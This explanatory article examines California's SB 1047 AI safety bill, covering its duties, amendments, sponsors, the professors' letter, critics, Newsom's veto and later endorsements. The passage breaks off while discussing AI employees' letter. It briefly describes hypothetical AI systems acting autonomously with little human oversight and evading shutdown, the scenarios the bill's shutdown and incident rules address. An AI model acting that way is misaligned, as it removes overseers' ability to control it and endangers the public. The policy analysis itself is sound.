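# The supporters of California's SB 1047: who they were, what they argued and how their claims have held up

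## The bill and the three groups that sponsored it

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. It would have required developers to test these models for the ability to cause catastrophes, take precautions against that risk and keep the means to shut the models down. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2024. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) places 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in California, so a state law on this subject would have had a wide reach.

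The people who wanted Newsom to sign the bill included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, the Hollywood actors' union SAG-AFTRA, more than a hundred employees of AI companies and, according to some polls, most California voters. Three advocacy groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, had been working on the bill since at least the spring.

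### What a developer would have had to do

The bill applied to "covered models". The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined these as models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. The bill also applied to a company that fine-tuned another company's covered model (trained it further on new data) if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A start-up that only built a product on another firm's model would have had no developer's duties.

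The bill targeted "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be criminal for a person; or other comparably grave harms. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The bill did not cover discrimination by hiring tools or libel by chatbots.

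If Newsom had signed the bill, it would have covered a company that set out in 2026 to train a model with $150 million of computing, past the 10^26 line. Before training started, the bill required the company to protect the model against theft and tampering, including by sophisticated attackers. The company also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the training, the model and every derivative the company controlled, but not copies that other people ran on their own machines. And it had to write a safety and security protocol that set out how it would test for critical harm, what it would do about the risks and when it would shut the model down. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company followed it. A senior employee was to be responsible for compliance, and the company had to publish a redacted copy and send one to the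 state Attorney General, who could ask for the full version.

Once the model exists, the company must assess whether it could reasonably cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records of its tests detailed enough for others to repeat them. It must also take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains, the company may not release the model or use it internally for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance.

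The company never needs a permit. Its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, signs a statement of compliance for the Attorney General within 30 days after the company first uses or releases the model, and again every year. An outside auditor also checks the company annually. The company must report any safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it. Incidents include theft of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the model acting without a user's request, but only if the event demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm.

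The bill also protects employees who take reasonable concerns about critical harm to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. The company may not stop them or punish them for it, even if nobody has broken a law. Contractors and unpaid safety advisers count as employees for this purpose. Companies that rent out computing power must identify customers who buy enough to train a covered model, and must be able to shut off their access.

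The Attorney General could sue the company if it broke these rules. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute, or $15 million for this company, and 30 per cent, or $45 million, for a later violation. These fines were small compared with the $500 million of damage that the bill used as a threshold. The company's larger exposure was to the monetary and punitive damages and the injunctions that the Attorney General could also seek. In deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the company had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how seriously the company had investigated the risks.

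### How the text changed, and the votes

The bill was considerably tougher in the spring. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, describes a version that had no cost threshold and covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any other model likely to perform about as well. Before training, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", in effect a finding that it could reasonably exclude dangerous capabilities. The developer certified that finding under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. A developer that could not make the finding had to adopt the shutdown capability, the protocol and the other safeguards before training.

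Over the summer, an Assembly committee removed the bill's exemption for models that developers had found safe and added outside audits starting in 2028, according to the California State Assembly analysis. On 15 August, Wiener made the changes that people usually mean when they say the bill was watered down.

The most important of these amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Under the old wording, a developer had to provide reasonable assurance that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk, which some critics read as close to a guarantee. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, which requires a developer to behave as a sensible person would in its position. Nathan Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the wording changed because models can behave in unexpected ways and nobody can foresee every harm. Calvin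 was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, so this is a sponsor's interpretation, but it fits the text.

The amendments also dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division. Its main tasks, such as updating the computing threshold and writing rules for auditors, went to the Government Operations Agency, under a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The amendments removed the perjury penalty, although Calvin noted that existing law on filing false documents with a public agency still applied. They also limited fines against developers to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat.

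Some of the amendments were stricter on developers. The official digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show the first yearly audit moving forward from 2028 to 2026. Companies also had to publish redacted versions of their protocols and audit reports, which they would previously have sent only to the state. A smaller edit in August favoured developers. The bill had banned release where there was an unreasonable risk that a model "can" cause critical harm, and the edit changed "can" to "will". The final bill can fairly be called weaker than the spring version on liability and state supervision, though it was arguably stronger on disclosure.

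The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32–1 on 21 May, the Assembly passed it by 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate passed the amended bill by 30–9 on 29 August. These tallies come from the European Audiovisual Observatory and match the official record. Two press releases from Senator Scott Wiener's office give slightly different figures. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* reports 49–15 for the Assembly, and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* reports 29–9 for the final Senate vote. His office issued both at the time of the votes, and most likely a member or two changed or added a vote afterwards. Senate opposition grew from one vote in May to nine in August, even as the bill became milder.

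### What the sponsors brought

In the California legislature, a "sponsor" is an outside organisation that proposes a bill or champions it. Sponsors commonly help with drafting, find witnesses, collect letters of support and lobby members. They have no vote, and the legislator who carries the bill is its author. Wiener was the author of SB 1047, three other senators were coauthors, and the three groups were sponsors.

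It is harder to establish which group contributed what. The fullest account is by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten. It needs to be read with care because Alexander supported the bill, wrote after its defeat, and relied on anonymous sources from the supporters' side for most of the story. He is openly guessing on some points.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research organisation led by the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks. Alexander says only that he imagines it supplied technical expertise. This is plausible, because the bill depends on computing thresholds, model weights and changes made to a model after training, and a legislator's office would want help with these. Calvin's overview shows the Action Fund explaining the amendments clause by clause within the campaign. This does not prove that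 its staff wrote particular provisions, and Wiener was already interested in AI. The *New York Times*, which Alexander quotes, traced his interest to "A.I. salons" he had attended in San Francisco in 2023.

Encode Justice, now called Encode, brought young people into the campaign. Sneha Revanur founded it as a teenager, and by 2024 it described itself as a movement of a thousand young people on every inhabited continent. Sunny Gandhi, its vice president of political affairs, spoke for it during the campaign. Encode also did much to win support in Hollywood. Dean Ball, a policy writer critical of the bill whom Astral Codex Ten quotes at length, credited it with recruiting more than a hundred members of SAG-AFTRA.

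Economic Security California Action, a progressive group concerned with economic power, had a different agenda. Its director, Teri Olle, talked about the bill mainly as a check on large technology companies. According to Alexander, the group came up with CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and others who could not afford to rent computing on the scale of the big companies, and "apparently someone made some kind of deal" to combine this with the safety provisions. The Judiciary Committee's analysis partly supports this account, since it shows that the 20 March version of the bill already had CalCompute and all three sponsors. It does not show who proposed the cluster or what anyone traded for it.

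Supporters tended to oversell CalCompute. Wiener's office announced that the bill would establish the cluster. The spring version did direct the state's technology department to create one, with help from consultants. But by August the bill called only for a 14-member consortium to plan the cluster and report by January 2026, and the consortium would start work only if the legislature funded it in a budget. Calvin wrote that the cluster was moving to the University of California, but the text only required the consortium to make "reasonable efforts" to put it there. CalCompute returned the following year in SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor bill, which Encode and Economic Security California Action also sponsored, according to a later California State Assembly analysis.

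The sponsors' statements on the day of the veto show how much their reasons differed. In the joint release by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), Calvin warned that catastrophic threats "may materialize quickly". Olle blamed the influence of a "deep pocketed tech industry". Gandhi spoke of young people inheriting the harm AI causes. Someone could accept any of these arguments and doubt the others, so a count of the bill's supporters does not show which argument persuaded them.

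### The campaign, and doubts about the sponsors' independence

After the legislature's final vote, the campaign focused on persuading Newsom to sign the bill. The sponsors reported that over 4,000 supporters called his office in September and over 7,000 people signed a petition organised by an allied group, Accountable Tech. On a campaign page, *Help spread the word!*, the sponsors asked creators and influencers to post short videos calling on Newsom to sign, and offered them talking points or a draft script.

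These numbers come from the campaign itself and measure how well it organised. Four thousand calls in a month is a respectable effort for three advocacy groups, but California has nearly 40 million people, and callers and petitioners select themselves, so the numbers can't replace a poll. The videos are even weaker evidence of public opinion, because the sponsors were willing to write them. These are ordinary lobbying tactics, and there is nothing improper about them.

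Critics also questioned the sponsors' motives. Their most personal charge was that Hendrycks had a conflict of interest, because he held equity in an AI company while promoting a law on AI. Alexander, who dismisses the critics as "trolls", reports on Astral Codex Ten that Hendrycks responded by giving up the equity, worth roughly $20 million, and treats this as proof of incorruptibility. That conclusion goes a little far. Giving up that much equity removed a financial motive from then on and is hard to reconcile with the idea that Hendrycks was motivated by money, but it could not settle whether the holding had influenced his earlier work on the bill. No evidence has emerged that it did. Hendrycks was also a safety adviser to Musk's company xAI, which the bill might well have regulated.

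A broader suspicion was that the whole bill served the biggest AI companies by burdening smaller rivals with paperwork. Alexander replies that OpenAI, Meta and Google all opposed it. This is a good but incomplete reply, since xAI supported the bill and Anthropic, another leading developer, came round to it after the August amendments. The cost threshold is a stronger reply, because the bill's paperwork for developers didn't apply to a rival too small to spend $100 million on training a model or $10 million on fine-tuning one.

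Ball argued that the actors Encode recruited knew little about catastrophic risk, that some dismissed it outright, and that they backed the bill out of a general dislike of AI. Alexander partly conceded this about the union, whose letter to Newsom seemed to him to be mostly about copied voices and lost jobs. He saw more specific concern with catastrophe in a later open letter from Hollywood. If Ball was right about even some of the signatories, members of the sponsors' coalition supported the bill without agreeing about the danger it was written to prevent.

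## Expert argument: the letter from Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell

On 7 August 2024, three computer scientists and a law professor wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both houses of the legislature in support of SB 1047. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Wiener made his last major amendments eight days later, so the professors endorsed a somewhat different bill from the one Newsom vetoed. The version they endorsed still required "reasonable assurance" and created a Frontier Model Division. It also set the threshold for fine-tuning by computing power alone, according to a July summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024).

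### The signatories

Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor at Toronto, won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. Stuart Russell of Berkeley co-wrote the field's standard textbook and directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Lawrence Lessig of Harvard is a founding figure of internet law and started Creative Commons, whose free licences let people share their work, so it was hard to dismiss him as an enemy of open-source software.

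Hinton and Bengio had backed the bill from the day Wiener introduced it. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, the February announcement from Wiener's office, Hinton asked for "legislation with real teeth" and Bengio called the bill a practical approach. Wiener's office reused Hinton's statement after the veto, although the bill was weaker by then. Bengio told TIME that companies would not solve the risks on their own while they raced for market share. Lessig told the magazine that California should move first because so many leading AI firms are based there. On the day of the veto, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action offered Russell to reporters as an expert.

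### The argument

The professors' case has four premises:

1. The next generation of AI could help people attack critical infrastructure or build weapons, and autonomous agents make this worse. The timing is uncertain, but the risks are probable enough to justify testing and precautions.
2. Voluntary commitments are not enough, because companies have "massive incentives" to break them.
3. SB 1047 contains the least that an effective law could contain.
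4. Congress is gridlocked, so California should act.

Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell concluded that California should enact the bill, and predicted that removing its basic measures would look like a mistake within a year.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise, and the professors gave little evidence for it beyond their own authority. They offered no probability and cited no experiment. Wiener (2024) was more specific four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He quoted an expert tester who had found that AI tools for biology went from "absolute crap a year ago to being quite good", and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both identified weapons risks in their own models. This is decent evidence that the capability was growing, but not of how likely anyone was to use it.

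The professors also argued that if the risks are science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for mitigating them. This argument fails because a company would have to pay for audits, security and lawyers even if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

On the second premise, they cited employees' accounts of "reckless" development at some frontier companies. Lessig (2024) added in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* that whistleblowers had shown some companies ignoring their own protocols. If so, the bill was valuable because it would have enforced promises that companies had already made.

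The professors should have argued more for their third premise. Representative Zoe Lofgren, one of the bill's main critics in Congress, supported its whistleblower protections and CalCompute. A law with only those parts and a duty to publish safety plans would have been weaker than SB 1047, but the professors did not explain why it would have been useless.

The fourth premise had a legal side as well as a political one. The Supreme Court had just ended "Chevron deference", under which judges accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Without it, agencies would find it harder to stretch old laws to cover AI. Even so, gridlock in Washington is a reason to pass some state law, but not SB 1047 in particular.

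### Aircraft, drugs and sandwich shops

The professors compared AI with aircraft and medicines, which companies and governments had made safe through deliberate effort. The comparison holds in one respect, since people can profit from a complicated product while strangers bear the risk, and outside rules have helped. But SB 1047 worked differently from the rules for aircraft and drugs. US regulators certify an aircraft design before it carries passengers and approve a drug before anyone sells it, using tests that the industry has refined over decades. The bill had no approval step, and the tests for dangerous AI capabilities were new.

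The professors' example of Boeing supports a stricter bill than SB 1047. Regulators had let Boeing's own staff do much of the safety certification of the 737 Max before two of the aircraft crashed. The professors concluded that self-regulation fails, yet they praised the bill for relying on companies' own assessments of risk.

They also wrote that AI systems capable of catastrophe faced fewer regulations than sandwich shops or hairdressers. This was fair for the United States in 2024 if only rules written specifically for AI are counted, but the number of rules is a poor measure of protection. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a Brookings article broadly friendly to the bill, notes that negligence law already required AI developers to take reasonable care.

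### Checking the claims about the bill

The claim that the bill had no licensing regime is correct. Under the final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the developer judges the risk before release and is accountable for that judgement afterwards.

The professors were also right that the bill did not impose strict liability, under which a company pays for harm however careful it was. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2024) objected to liability "regardless of culpability", but the bill's text does not support that reading. Penalties required a violation, and the quality of the company's precautions counted in its defence. Brookings points out that even the earlier "reasonable assurance" standard expressly did not mean certainty. Critics could fairly say that nobody knew what reasonable care meant for a frontier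 model. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, predicted that companies would copy one another's safety practices to stay out of court, and that better methods would suffer.

The term "self-assessment" was accurate but incomplete. Developers would have judged their own models' risks, but when the professors wrote, the bill already provided for outside audits, as the California State Assembly analysis records. The auditors would have checked whether a company had complied with the law, not independently measured the danger. Lessig later gave the audits as one reason companies fought the bill.

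The professors said that the bill applied only to models costing over $100 million to train. Their description left out the bill's coverage of fine-tuned models and its duties on companies that rent out computing power. Three cases show what the bill covered. They use the estimate in Wiener's February announcement that 10^26 operations would cost over $100 million. At that price, $1 million buys at most 10^24 operations.

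- A start-up that spends $5 million on fine-tuning a covered model gets at most 5 × 10^24 operations. It is below both of the final bill's lines for fine-tuning (3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million) and has no developer's duties.
- A start-up that spends $12 million passes the dollar line but gets at most 1.2 × 10^25 operations, so it is still exempt. If computing became 60 per cent cheaper, the same money would buy 3 × 10^25 operations and the company would be a developer with the full set of duties.
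- A new $90 million model is exempt however many operations went into it.

The version of the bill that the professors endorsed was less favorable to the first start-up. It set no minimum spending threshold for fine-tuning, so a $5 million project would have been covered once computing prices had fallen by about five-sixths. The August amendment added a threshold, so the professors' claim about scope fits the final bill better than the earlier version.

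The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* pointed out an odd result of the price rule. One company could spend $110 million on a model and fall under the law, while a rival that trained an equally powerful model for less six months later would not. In June 2024 Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation told TIME that no existing system would be covered. That is now out of date. Outside estimates put xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, above 10^26 operations, and other models have followed. Leading companies seldom publish their training compute, so there is no exact current count.

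The professors claimed that European and Chinese rules were more restrictive than SB 1047 but gave no details. An industry coalition replied through NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, that some of SB 1047's mandates went beyond the EU's AI Act, also without details. Both claims can be right. The EU's law covers many more systems, including hiring tools, and its threshold for the most powerful general-purpose models is 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. China requires companies to register public generative AI services with the state. But SB 1047 would have required a yearly outside audit and a shutdown capability, which the EU's act does not require for general-purpose models.

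The professors argued that leaving California would be pointless, because the law would apply to anyone doing business there, and that no large developer would abandon the world's fifth-largest economy. Wiener added that people had wrongly predicted that companies would leave over the state's privacy law. This is persuasive about large companies, but the critics' claim was about start-ups. Jeffrey Quesnelle, the founder of the start-up Nous Research, said that his company had begun moving its offices out of the state because of the bill. Moving would probably not have changed its legal position, but people act on fears about a law as well as on its text. Lofgren raised the likelier possibility that companies might keep products off the Californian market, as Meta had just done with some models in Europe. Because the bill was vetoed, these predictions were never tested.

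### Li, Bengio and open models

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, published the best-known academic criticism of the bill the day before the professors' letter. In *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm...* (Li, 2024), she objected that it would punish developers for misuse they could not predict. She also argued that its "kill switch" would discourage people from building on open models, which anyone can download and modify, and that universities would suffer most because they depend on such models. She considered the bill's threshold for covering a model arbitrary.

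Bengio (2024) replied in the same magazine, Fortune, on 15 August with *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*. He wrote that the shutdown requirement covered only models a developer controlled, and that the drafters had included this exception so that open-source developers could comply. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, answered Li's complaint about prediction by saying that the bill covered a short list of catastrophic harms, not every possible use.

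Li's concern about shutdown had more merit than her critics allowed. The June version of the bill limited the shutdown duty to copies and derivatives "controlled by a developer", but another phrase still referred to "a covered model" without that limit. Brookings judged the wording ambiguous, and the final amendments fixed it.

Bengio's reply did not resolve her worry about universities. Academics would be affected if Meta stopped giving its models away, even if they never trained a $100 million model themselves. Bengio more or less accepted that the most advanced open models would face real obstacles. He cited an open model that people were using on a huge scale to make child sexual abuse images, in breach of its terms, and said nobody could now withdraw it. For far more capable models, he thought a democratic process should decide how much risk to accept, rather than the most reckless company.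 The two really disagreed on this point. Brookings reports that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for under $2.50, so a jury might well have found it careless to release a dangerous one.

Li and Bengio each had ties to one side of the debate, though these don't make either argument wrong. Fortune (2024) reported that Li's start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million, and TIME reports that its backers included the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, a leading opponent of the bill. Wiener's office helped arrange Bengio's article.

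### Misuse, hypothetical risks and Congress

The coalition's main complaint in the NetChoice letter was that SB 1047 "regulates model development instead of misuse". Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, similarly said that governments should regulate applications and leave general-purpose technology alone. This is sensible for most harms. If someone commits fraud with a chatbot, the state can prosecute the fraudster. Regulating misuse works less well for a mass-casualty attack, where punishment comes too late and the attacker may not care about it. It is also unclear how this approach would work when a model causes damage on its own, because there is no misuser to punish.

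The coalition called the harms "entirely theoretical". It cited research that found language models cannot acquire new skills independently and so pose no existential threat. Even if that finding is correct, it has little bearing on the risk that someone uses a model to help build a weapon.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. VentureBeat reports that he was responding in September to Hinton's endorsement of a letter by AI company employees, though people sometimes treat the remark as his answer to the professors. He attributed this view to the employees' inexperience and their inflated ideas of their employers' lead. Those explanations can hardly apply to Hinton or Bengio, but they too disagreed with LeCun about the pace of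 progress, and neither side's 2024 statements settled the question.

Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on the same day as the professors' letter. She argued that the science of AI safety was too young to support the bill's duties, and that the bill neglected demonstrable harms such as discrimination and deepfakes in favour of hypothetical ones (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). On 15 August, she and seven other House Democrats from California repeated much of this to Newsom, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", Fortune reported.

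Lessig replied that rejecting the bill because it ignored other harms was like rejecting a wildfire law because it did nothing about floods. Wiener listed nine other AI bills then before the legislature, on subjects from deepfakes to automated decisions. Lessig also corrected Lofgren on a detail, noting that developers had to "consider" outside guidance, not obey it. Her point about immature science still holds, because a company can't easily show that it tested with reasonable care when experts don't agree on what a good test is. Wiener answered that a legislature that waits for settled standards will never act.

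After the veto, Lofgren said in a statement from the House Science Committee Democrats that the issue belonged at the federal level and that Congress was acting on it. Wiener had already countered that, apart from the TikTok ban, Congress had passed no major technology law since the days of floppy disks. Mark Lemley, a prominent technology lawyer, took a middle position in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*. He preferred national rules but saw little prospect of them, and still doubted that the bill's benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

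### The veto message

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill but accepted part of the professors' case. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". However, he objected to regulating models by their size. He wrote that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting. He added that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the public would have a false sense of security.

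The argument about settings is weak for this bill. The setting in which a company deploys a model matters a great deal for a risk like unfair hiring, but much less for the risk that the model can explain how to make a pathogen, even if most customers use it to write emails.

Newsom's point about small models is better. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but it could not have lowered the $100 million minimum training cost, which would only have risen with inflation. The law would not have covered a dangerous model that cost $20 million to train from scratch.

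Wiener replied that the governor was faulting the bill for going both too far and not far enough. He also said it was "patently absurd" to suggest the bill lacked an empirical basis, since leading AI researchers had helped to craft it. The first reply fails because a rule based on size can both catch harmless large models and overlook dangerous small ones. The second relies on the experts' standing, and Newsom's critics and supporters could both cite respected experts.

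### When experts disagree

The sponsors said more than 70 academic researchers supported the bill. The opposing *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* listed 228 signatories, including LeCun, Ion Stoica and Matei Zaharia of Berkeley, and Surya Ganguli of Stanford. The totals are not worth comparing, because anyone could sign the opponents' letter through an online form. Its signatories included investors, students and a retired person, and at least four names appear twice.

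The professors' letter shows that respected experts feared catastrophic AI. Anyone who called that fear "science fiction" had to explain why two founders of deep learning took it seriously. People with similar credentials looked at the same technology and disagreed, so the letter doesn't prove that the fear was justified.

They also have more authority on some of the letter's claims than on others. Bengio, Hinton and Russell are well placed to judge how capable AI systems may become, and Lessig is well placed to judge what the bill said about liability. None of them is a specialist in biological weapons or in where companies choose to locate, but the letter makes confident claims about both.

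A legislator can take precautions without deciding which experts are right, but the size of the risk still matters. If the bill had cut the yearly chance of a $500 million disaster by one percentage point, it would have saved an average of $5 million a year, and compliance at several large companies could easily cost more. If the disaster also killed a thousand people, and each life were valued at the $10 million or more that US regulators commonly use, the saving would exceed $100 million a year. The professors didn't estimate how likely such a disaster was or how much the bill would reduce the chance.

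## Endorsements and polls: Musk, Hollywood, unions, AI company staff and voters

Most of the bill's famous supporters outside academia endorsed it late. Elon Musk did so two days before the Assembly voted, and the letters from AI company employees, the actors' union and Hollywood reached Newsom in September, when only he could still stop it. Few of them made a new argument about the danger, but some had inside knowledge of the companies and others spoke against their own financial interest, so their support added evidence that the professors' letter could not provide.

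### Elon Musk

On 26 August 2024, Musk wrote on X that SB 1047 was "a tough call and will make some people upset" but that California should "probably" pass it. Fox Business' *Elon Musk endorses California AI regulation bill* (2024) prints the post in full. Musk's only argument was that he had wanted AI regulation for over 20 years because governments regulate any technology that may endanger the public. This argument supports AI regulation in general and would apply to many other bills.

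Musk's endorsement was less independent than it looked. In *California's Draft AI Law Would Protect More Than Just People*, Hendrycks writes that he had explained the bill to Musk days earlier, and that Musk asked to check the text for fairness and potential for abuse, then announced his support the next day. Hendrycks took the endorsement as a sign of Musk's long commitment to regulation. He does not mention in the article that he was also safety adviser to xAI, Musk's AI company. Quach (2024), in *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts*, had reported that role in June, and that Musk had donated millions to the Future of Life Institute, another group that backed the bill.

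Musk also had a quarrel with OpenAI, which had come out against the bill the week before. *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* (Hetzner, 2024) recounts that he co-founded the company in 2015, fell out with its chief executive, Sam Altman, and sued it twice. Spite may have been a motive, but SB 1047 would have been an odd way to act on it, because xAI would have had the same duties as OpenAI, even if Musk had kept his promise to leave California (*Elon Musk unexpectedly offers support for California’s AI bill*, 2024). He was not doing Wiener a favour either, since he had publicly insulted the senator in July. The post is decent evidence that Musk thought his own company could live with the bill, but it adds almost nothing on how dangerous AI is.

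Since then, Musk's company xAI has challenged three state AI laws in court. In December 2025 it sued California over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. In its complaint, xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), and the company appealed. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were already working to comply by that summer.

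In April 2026 xAI sued Colorado over its AI Act (Simpson 2026, *xAI v. Bonta*). The act banned "algorithmic discrimination", and Colorado had repealed it by July (Sequeira 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). Later that month xAI sued Minnesota over a ban on tools that make fake nude images. In September xAI lost its request for an injunction, largely because it had waited so long to file, and appealed again (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*).

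None of these laws deals with catastrophic risk, so Musk can oppose them without contradicting his support for SB 1047. The California case comes closest to a conflict. xAI argues in that case that forced disclosure violates the First Amendment. Tech Policy Press' *What data was your AI trained on?*, an article by opponents of the suit, warns that a win would give companies a "roadmap" for attacking every state law on AI transparency, including SB 53. SB 1047 would have made xAI publish redacted versions of its safety protocol and audit reports. A company with this view of the First Amendment might well have endorsed the bill in August and later challenged parts of it in court.

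### Actors, women's groups and unions

The settlement of SAG-AFTRA's 2023 strike required film studios to get a performer's informed consent, and to pay the performer, before creating a digital replica. In September 2024 the union, which represents about 160,000 performers, asked Newsom to sign SB 1047, in a letter first published in The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI* (2024).

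SAG-AFTRA accurately described the bill as a duty to test for and guard against disasters such as cyberattacks on infrastructure or new bioweapons. The union wrote that it knew the dangers of AI "all too well" because people had made deepfake pornography of its members and stolen their likenesses, but SB 1047 would not have addressed either problem. Newsom signed two other bills to protect performers' likenesses that month, at the union's headquarters. According to SAG-AFTRA, AB 2602 requires a performer's informed consent before anyone uses a digital replica, and AB 1836 protects the voices and likenesses of dead performers.

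The second letter, from Artists for Safe AI, came out on 24 September, a week after Newsom signed those laws. The Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024) counted more than 125 names, including Shonda Rhimes, Pedro Pascal and the union's president, Fran Drescher. By the day of the veto, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action claimed over 180 artists. The signatories thanked Newsom for the replica laws and said that SB 1047 was "about protecting everyone". They wrote that grave threats from AI were no longer science fiction and cited warnings from engineers and academics.

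Dean Ball argued that many of the actors Encode recruited simply disliked AI. That criticism fits the first letter better than the second. The union's examples of harm all concerned its members' images. But Ball also wrote, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, that this group likes anything that "hurts AI". The union's record contradicts this, since both the strike settlement and AB 2602 allow digital replicas if the performer agrees. A union that only wanted to hurt AI would have demanded a ban.

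The artists' letter is entirely about catastrophe, and its signatories had just got the protection they wanted for themselves. One of them, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, said in a statement that the industry should move "as fast as we can while being careful not to break anything", a position that is not hostile to technology. According to Alexander, Gordon-Levitt had been involved for years in effective altruism, a movement that takes AI catastrophe seriously.

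Still, people can sign a letter without believing everything in it. Ball said some of the actors dismissed catastrophic risk, but he named nobody and nobody surveyed the signatories, so that part of his claim remains unverified. He gets some support from a letter of 19 September on the website of NAVA (2024), the voice actors' association, which asked Newsom to sign SB 1047 together with AB 2013, the training-data law, in which voice actors have an obvious stake. The letter also shows how little the bill's supporters had in common, since Musk's company later tried to overturn AB 2013.

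Ball mostly worried that people concerned with AI safety would go on to join "an unholy alliance" with unions and campaigners against misinformation, and end up opposing technology in general. He suggested that they break SB 1047 into smaller bills on audits, whistleblowers and transparency. This strategic advice could be good even if every actor had signed for the right reasons.

The women's groups acknowledged that they relied on experts. The National Organization for Women, with around 500,000 members, wrote that the dangers experts described would disproportionately affect vulnerable groups, including women. Its president, Christian Nunes, told The Verge that she saw the bill as part of a wider effort to hold large technology companies accountable. Fund Her, a political committee that helps elect progressive women, warned that guardrails would come too late once someone had built an "independent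 thinking AI". Both groups compared AI with social media, which they thought governments had regulated too late. The Service Employees International Union (SEIU), with nearly two million members, also backed the bill, as did the Iron Workers and the California Federation of Labor Unions.

The National Organization for Women repeated Hinton's and Bengio's warnings, but that isn't a further reason to believe them. These groups brought political pressure. The artists reminded Newsom, "We voted for you." The week before, he had told the Los Angeles Times that his decision on a bill like this depended on how persuasive "the last person on the call was".

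### Employees, whistleblowers and the companies

On 9 September, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement supporting the bill. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) names Hinton among the signatories, along with Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling very advanced AI, and Rob Keele, xAI's head of legal. The signatories wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", including wider access to biological weapons, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for severe harms and put safeguards in place.

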